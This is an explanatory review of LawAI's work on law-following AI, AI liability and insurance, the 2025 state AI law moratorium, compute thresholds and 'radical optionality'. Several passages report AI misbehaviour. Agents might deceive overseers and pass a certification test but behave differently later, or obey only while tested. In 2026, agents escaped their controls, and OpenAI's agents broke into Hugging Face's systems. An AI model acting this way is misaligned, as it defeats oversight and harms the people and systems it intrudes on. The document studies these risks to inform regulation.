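An AI agent has to understand the law before it can follow it, and language models have quickly become better at this. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82.2% of the time on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks for language models, but scored only 59.2% on recalling the rules. GPT-5 later scored almost twenty percentage points higher on the benchmark than GPT-3.5. In law school exams, GPT-3.5 got no better than a B in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in spring 2025. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so knowledge of the law is probably no longer the main obstacle.

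An agent can know the law and still break it. The article's evidence on whether agents obey the law is indirect. OpenAI's 2025 test of GPT-4.5 measured whether the model followed company policy, not the law. The model refused 85% to 99% of requests that broke the policy and complied with 71% to 85% of acceptable ones. Norman Mu and colleagues found that almost all the models they tested had trouble following rules even in simple scenarios.

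None of these tests measured how often an agent breaks the law. A direct experiment would give agents tasks that they could complete lawfully or unlawfully, order some agents to take the unlawful route, and count the refusals. O'Keefe and colleagues need a similar experiment because their proposal depends on a test that agents must pass before deployment.

O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that developers do not know how to make agents reliably follow any set of constraints, and that a capable agent might deceive the people who oversee it. An agent might therefore pass the test and behave differently afterwards. This problem affects every plan for controlling advanced AI, but it is especially awkward here because a government that trusted the certificate might put agents in charge of a prison or a weapon that it would otherwise have left to people.

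AI companies have tried to give their models some respect for the law. By early 2025, OpenAI's published rules for its models told them to comply with applicable laws, and the principles Anthropic used to train its model Claude discouraged illegal activity. O'Keefe and colleagues take this as a sign that developers consider obedience to the law a realistic goal, but they say it is unclear how well the models comply.

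Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, studied rogue AI agents during a LawAI fellowship. In Thompson's model, limited budgets and government sanctions lead agents with strange goals to behave normally. Thompson concludes that legal institutions can partly replace technical alignment. This would weaken the case for regulating how agents are designed, although sanctions work only on agents that expect to get caught and have something to lose.

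The workshop participants disagreed about liability for similar reasons. Some thought that courts could adapt the rules that hold employers and corporations liable for their staff. Daniel Schwarcz was more sceptical because most AI companies will have insurance, so liability will make them careful only if insurers price the risk well or push them to reduce it. Insurers do not seem to have done this in cybersecurity. Few participants disputed that liability would deter government agents less if they were machines. The case for law-following AI is therefore considerably stronger in government than in business, as O'Keefe and colleagues also believe.

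O'Keefe and colleagues describe the risk of slowing down the state as "perhaps the most significant objection" to their plan. If the tests are slow or too strict, agencies may fall behind in using AI. They think good design can avoid this, but have not yet shown how.

### Treaties and chips

Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi applied the idea to international law in *Treaty-Following AI* (2025). A state would deploy agents that refuse any order that would breach a particular treaty. Other states could then rely on the agents' design as well as the government's promise, and the agents would in effect carry out parts of the treaty automatically. This could help with agreements that fail because neither side trusts the other. But the other states would need a way to check the agents, and governments are unlikely to let rivals inspect their military systems. Two states may also read the same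 treaty differently, and they often have no court that both accept.

O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) is an earlier framework for international AI governance, led by the United States and its allies. It is one of several proposals to regulate AI through the specialised chips it runs on. Chips are a convenient target because they are easy to detect and count, and only a few companies make them. The Fordham article connects this approach to law-following AI. Manufacturers might build chips that run an agent only if it has a certificate that it follows the law, though the certificate would be only as reliable as the test behind it. Congress could require the government to use only those chips.

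### O'Keefe's writing in 2026

O'Keefe's more recent work focuses on government. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, published in May 2026, takes its title from the US Constitution's phrase for the Senate's role in approving the president's senior appointments, and extends the idea to major government uses of AI. The reasoning fits the Fordham article, which stresses that the American system controls officials partly by deciding who may hold power. If an AI system does the work of thousands of officials, it seems odd for the president to install it without the approval that a single senior appointee would need. But a Senate vote could be slow and partisan, and senators would need technical advice to judge whether a system was safe.

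*Suspicious Minds*, published in November 2026, has the subtitle "Unmonitorable AI Undermines Accountability". An AI system is unmonitorable if people cannot follow what it is doing or why. This matters for law-following AI because much of the evidence about an agent's intent would come from its written reasoning. If developers build agents whose reasoning nobody can read, courts will find it harder to tell a crime from an accident, and regulators will find it harder to tell an obedient agent from one that obeys only while it is being tested.

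## Mackenzie Arnold's team on liability, preemption and frontier AI rules

Mackenzie Arnold's US Law & Policy team drafts model laws, reviews bills and briefs staff in Congress and the state legislatures. According to LawAI's 2025 report, its research covers liability and insurance, compute (the specialised hardware that AI runs on), and regulators' powers and procedures.

### Liability and insurance

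A safety rule sets requirements for companies before anything has gone wrong, so lawmakers have to predict the harm. Liability applies afterwards, when a court can look at what happened. The prospect of paying damages also gives companies a reason to be careful. Arnold's team asks how tort law and insurance markets will handle AI if nobody changes them, and where they will fall short.

Arnold and Gabriel Weil, now a law professor at the University of Houston, addressed this question in April 2025 in comments on a California working group's draft report on frontier models. In the comments, which LawAI published, they argued that liability is suited to risks that nobody can yet describe well. They also thought insurance would probably not work without liability, since a company that does not expect to lose a lawsuit has little reason to buy coverage.

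Weil wants liability to do much more than this. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung had argued that tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) disagreed in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that developers and their customers get most of the benefit from more capable models, while most of the risk falls on people who never agreed to it. Liability addresses this by making the developer pay for the harm. Lawmakers don't need to know which precautions work best, since the developer has a reason to find out.

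Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, the summary of a talk Weil gave at Harvard, lists the parts of the scheme:

- strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it was careful
- compulsory insurance, with more cover for models that have more dangerous capabilities
- punitive damages for risks too large for anyone to insure

Strict liability is the most familiar of these. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, points out that the law already applies it to people who blast with dynamite or keep a pet tiger. The punitive damages are much more unusual. The threat of a lawsuit cannot deter a developer from risking a catastrophe that would bankrupt it many times over or leave no court to hear the case. Weil therefore wants courts to award punitive damages for that risk earlier, when a smaller, related accident leads to a lawsuit.

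The following example of how this could work uses invented numbers. A developer is about to release an AI agent that might cause either of two accidents. The expected harm from each accident is its chance of happening multiplied by its cost.

| Outcome | Chance | Harm | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller accident | 1 in 10 | $10 million | $1 million |
| Catastrophe | 1 in 10,000 | $1 trillion | $100 million |

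The developer could never pay a trillion dollars, so ordinary liability makes it consider little more than the $1 million. To add the missing $100 million, a court would have to award $1 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident, because a one-in-ten chance of paying $1 billion has an expected cost of $100 million.

Suppose a $20 million safety measure would halve both risks. Under ordinary liability, it would save the developer about $500,000 in expected damages, so the developer would not buy it. The punitive damages would raise that saving to $50.5 million, which would justify the purchase.

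The result depends heavily on the chance of catastrophe. If that chance were one in a million, the correct award would be $10 million, a hundredth as much. A jury would have to choose between these figures with almost no data.

### Objections to Weil's scheme

One problem is proof. Geistfeld (2026) writes in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that many tort scholars think victims will usually be unable to prove negligence or a defect because AI decisions are so opaque. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but a victim still has to show that the AI system caused the harm. This could be very hard if, for example, a terrorist had used a chatbot alongside textbooks and human advice.

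LawAI's *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* deals with a related problem in ordinary negligence law, where a developer can argue that nobody could have foreseen the strange way its agent injured someone. The article proposes that courts relax the foreseeability test when deciding whether the developer owed the victim a duty of care. They would still examine the facts closely when deciding whether the developer breached that duty and whether the breach caused the injury.

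Geistfeld instead worries that strict liability may make AI safer but still leave potential victims worse off, if it raises their own insurance costs by more than the extra safety is worth. R Street, a free-market think tank, objects more broadly that new AI liability laws would add to a "litigation tax" and delay better products.

Weil proposes compulsory insurance to deal with companies that cannot pay damages. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) argues that this is better than letting developers choose their own safety auditors, because an insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money. This is a good reason to trust an insurer's judgement more than a hired auditor's. But insurers have done little to improve cybersecurity, as Daniel Schwarcz noted at LawAI's Cambridge workshop, and they cannot cover a trillion-dollar loss. Weil's scheme therefore still needs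 punitive damages for the worst risks.

The punitive damages are also the part most exposed to legal challenge. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that courts have never used them in this way and that they may violate the Constitution's guarantee of due process. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would be valid. The award in the illustration is a hundred times the compensation. Weil's paper discusses the constitutional problem. A statute that set out the method in advance might reduce the problem by giving developers fair warning, but it would not make the estimates more reliable.

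Trout also thinks such awards would be too "noisy" for developers to learn from them what to do differently. He would have the government cover catastrophic losses and charge each developer according to its risk. This avoids much of the litigation, but someone still has to estimate the same tiny probabilities to set the charges.

In *The Limits of Liability*, a LawAI post from August 2024, Weil writes that liability is a poor way to fund safety research, which benefits every developer whether or not they contributed, and that it does little about governments that are immune from lawsuits. The case for strict liability and insurance looks fairly strong for accidents that victims can trace to a developer, but pricing catastrophes through punitive damages requires estimates that courts are badly placed to make.

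### The moratorium on state AI laws

Congress can override state liability rules and safety laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing almost any AI law for ten years. Supporters of the ban put it in a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority through a procedure called reconciliation. Opponents can block most other bills unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate.

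The Byrd Rule stops senators from using this shortcut for ordinary policy. Each provision must change federal spending or revenue, and the change must not be "merely incidental" to some other purpose. A provision that changes neither can still qualify if it is a necessary condition of one that does. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on whether a provision complies. If the presiding officer rules that it does not, senators need 60 votes to overturn the ruling.

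In *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule*, Weil (2025) argued that the House moratorium failed this test. Its only link to the budget was $500 million for the Commerce Department to update its own AI and computer systems, which the department could do whether or not California regulated chatbots. Weil cited two 2021 decisions in which the parliamentarian rejected a higher minimum wage and legal status for some undocumented immigrants, although both would have affected the budget far more directly.

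In the Senate, Ted Cruz's version of the text then required states to comply with the moratorium as a condition of receiving federal money. The parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, advised that this satisfied the Byrd Rule. Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) called her advice a surprise. It does not show that Weil was wrong about the House bill, because a condition on a grant is much more closely linked to spending than the House provision was.

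Arnold and Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow on the team, found problems in the new version of the moratorium too. The money at stake came from a broadband programme, to which the bill added $500 million. Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* that a court would probably read the text as also covering the $42.45 billion already in the programme. A state that enforced an AI law could then lose far more than its share of the new money.

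They also said the text seemed to let private companies enforce the moratorium. Under it, no state receiving the money "may enforce" certain AI laws, and courts had allowed airlines to sue on the basis of similar wording in the Airline Deregulation Act. A grant can require a state to promise not to enforce its laws, but letting an AI company sue that state is different because the company is not a party to the grant. Arnold and Bullock suggested fixing both problems by making the loss of the new money the only penalty.

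The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the moratorium, so it never had to settle these points. By then the moratorium's supporters had shortened it to five years and added exceptions, including one for "generally applicable" laws, whose scope was unclear.

It is hard to say how much LawAI contributed to this result. LawAI reports that its team briefed congressional staff and became a "go-to advisor" on the subject. The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, quoted its finding about the $42.45 billion, so the analysis reached readers well beyond AI safety groups. That finding was probably more useful to senators than the procedural argument, because it showed how much their own states could lose. But the 99 to 1 vote suggests the moratorium had many other problems.

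### The executive order and gradual preemption

The White House then tried to restrict state AI laws without Congress. A draft executive order leaked in November 2025, and President Trump signed an order in December. The plan included an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge these laws in court and limits on federal grants to states that had them.

In its commentary on the leaked draft, LawAI doubted that the task force had good legal grounds for its lawsuits and raised concerns about withholding the grants. A president cannot displace a state law by order alone. The task force has to show that the state law conflicts with the Constitution, a federal statute or a valid federal regulation, and Congress had passed no general AI statute. Congress also controls federal spending, so an agency needs legal authority to add new conditions to a grant.

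Even a weak legal threat can discourage a state from passing a law, a possible effect that Bullock discussed with The Verge. New York still enacted the RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier developers, in the same month that Trump signed the order. California had enacted a similar law, SB 53, in September. Both laws require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. A LawAI primer from March 2026 says the two laws are beginning to work as a national standard.

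The same primer describes rulings against state AI laws on different grounds, in which federal judges blocked election deepfake laws in Hawaii and California because the laws could restrict protected speech such as satire. Congress has passed a law against sharing intimate images, including deepfakes, without consent, but by spring 2026 it had not replaced the state frontier AI laws with a federal one.

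Bullock's *AI Federalism* (December 2025) proposes more gradual preemption. Congress would displace a narrow category of state law only when it adopted a federal policy on the same subject. For example, a federal transparency law could replace the transparency rules in SB 53 and the RAISE Act and leave state liability law alone. The federal policy could be to have no rules, as long as Congress had decided this for that particular subject.

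In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that if Congress banned state AI laws now, it would probably neither repeal the ban nor pass a replacement for years, since it passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. They also say that Congress has never preempted nearly all state regulation of a new technology before deciding on its own approach.

The main counterargument is that developers may face fifty sets of rules in the meantime. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier defended the moratorium, arguing partly that conflicting state liability rules would hurt small developers, according to Weil's (2025) reply, *The Case for AI Liability*. Winter and Bullock consider this patchwork "almost purely hypothetical" for frontier models. That is plausible while California and New York have similar laws, but it is less convincing for AI in general, since states enacted almost 150 AI laws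 in 2025. Gradual preemption also requires Congress to act repeatedly, and Winter and Bullock's figures show that it rarely acts.

### Which models a law should cover

A law on frontier AI has to separate the few models that might be dangerous from the rest. A compute threshold does this by setting a cutoff for the number of operations used in training. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

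In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, which LawAI lists among its US team's main publications, Matteo Pistillo, Suzanne Van Arsdale, Lennart Heim and Winter defend training compute thresholds as a first filter for choosing which models deserve a closer look. Tests of what a model can do then determine how to treat it. More training compute has generally produced more capable models, and a developer can estimate the amount before training starts. Regulators can also measure it more easily than data or algorithms.

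The weakness is that capability can grow without more training computation. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of ability every year. After three years, a developer could match a model that was just over the threshold using an eighth of the computation, which would put the new model far below the threshold. Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer each time someone uses it, which adds nothing to the training total. Models that the filter misses for these reasons don't get a closer look.

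A threshold based on training cost has a similar problem. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock note that a few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model, and that the final training run for its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. The comparison is somewhat overstated because that figure leaves out earlier experiments and the later training in reasoning, but SB 1047 would probably still not have covered the model.

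Winter and Bullock would let an agency define "frontier model" and update the definition, since amending a statute can take many months. This gives unelected officials a say over which companies face regulation. California's legislature had considered a more flexible definition for SB 1047, and probably added a fixed amount to reassure startups. Winter and Bullock accept some loss of certainty to keep the rule useful, and would limit the agency's powers and have elected politicians supervise it.

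### Radical optionality

The flexible definition is part of a broader strategy that LawAI calls radical optionality, in which governments would avoid heavy rules for now but quickly build the ability to regulate well later. Arnold presented the idea in a talk at Harvard, and Winter and Bullock's essay of April 2026 sets it out in full. Bullock (2026) describes it as "a sort of organizing principle" for LawAI's research and consulting.

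The argument assumes that AI might bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years, and that nobody knows what such AI systems will be able to do or how best to govern them. It also assumes that a technology with major military uses will need some government oversight, and that governments need years to hire experts and set up secure ways to handle information, so they cannot wait until the systems exist.

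Winter and Bullock oppose adopting strict rules now because governments are bad at predicting technology. In 1992 Congress regulated home taping, and personal computers soon made most of the law obsolete. They also oppose leaving everything to the market, since hardly anyone would leave nuclear weapons to it.

The "radical" part is that they want governments to spend "an extraordinary amount of money, effort, and political capital" on keeping their options open, because the stakes are so high. They think a measure can be worth paying for even if there is a 95% chance that the money is wasted. This is reasonable for an agency with a budget of a few million dollars, but it is too permissive as a general rule, because almost any proposal has some small chance of helping and officials still have to choose between them.

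The proposals themselves are more modest:

- **Information:** Developers would publish general safety information and give sensitive details to a federal agency. Independent auditors would later check both. Under a reporting rule proposed during the Biden administration and since abandoned, about five companies would have had to send one email every few months.
- **Whistleblowers:** Federal law would protect employees who report serious dangers even if nobody has broken a law. SB 53 protects only certain employees, mainly those who work on catastrophic risk.
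- **Testing:** Congress would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US body that tests AI models, a permanent legal basis and more money. Its British counterpart has about ten times its funding.
- **Security:** The government would write voluntary standards for protecting models from theft, and could require companies to meet them to win federal contracts.
- **Staff:** Agencies would hire more experts and could form a reserve of specialists from industry to call on in an emergency.

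In *Import AI 456*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) agrees with all the recommendations, which shows that at least one industry leader does not find them burdensome. But he questions Winter and Bullock's claim that these powers are too weak to invite abuse, because a determined government can often turn a modest power into a much more forceful one.

Winter and Bullock's essay contains an example of this problem. During a contract dispute in 2026, the Department of Defense used powers meant for foreign adversaries against Anthropic, until a federal judge temporarily blocked its decision to label the company a supply chain risk. In response to this danger, Winter and Bullock leave out any expansion of emergency powers and suggest that governments should use only law-following AI. These limits help, but the department used powers it already had, and a better-informed government could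 use existing powers more effectively too.

The Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that the president could remove the leaders of the Federal Trade Commission, which had been independent. A reader commenting under Bullock's article argued that such direct political control makes it hard for an agency to build up expert staff. Radical optionality relies on expertise that lasts for years, so this difficulty may be a greater obstacle than the cost.

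Another reader pointed out that governments still have to decide when to use the powers they have built up. One solution is a rule that takes effect automatically when a condition is met. In January 2026 LawAI published a proposal for rules that would start only once AI could do most of the compliance work cheaply. In its example, an export rule for risky models would begin when an automated tool could identify the models it covers with error rates of at most 1%, for no more than $10,000 per model. This would spare small companies large legal bills. But LawAI acknowledges that an official who opposed the rule could delay it by refusing to declare the tool good enough. A dangerous model might also appear before the tool was ready.

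Arnold asked for more immediate action in August 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had disclosed that AI agents had escaped their controls. In one case, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Arnold said that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate, and more information about how companies use their models internally. These measures fit radical optionality because they mainly give the government information. His call for them also suggests that governments may not have long to prepare before they must decide on stricter rules.

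Bullock also considers Weil's liability scheme compatible with radical optionality. Insurance and ordinary damages are compatible, but a billion-dollar award for a near miss would place a heavy burden on a developer, which the strategy is supposed to avoid for now.

### The legal structure of AI companies

LawAI has published little on nonprofit control of AI companies, public benefit corporations (companies whose charters include a public purpose) or OpenAI's restructuring. Winter and Bullock address the subject in one sentence of their essay, writing that clever corporate structures have so far failed to make companies put the public first. Outside LawAI, O'Keefe worked on a related idea, the 2020 Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits.
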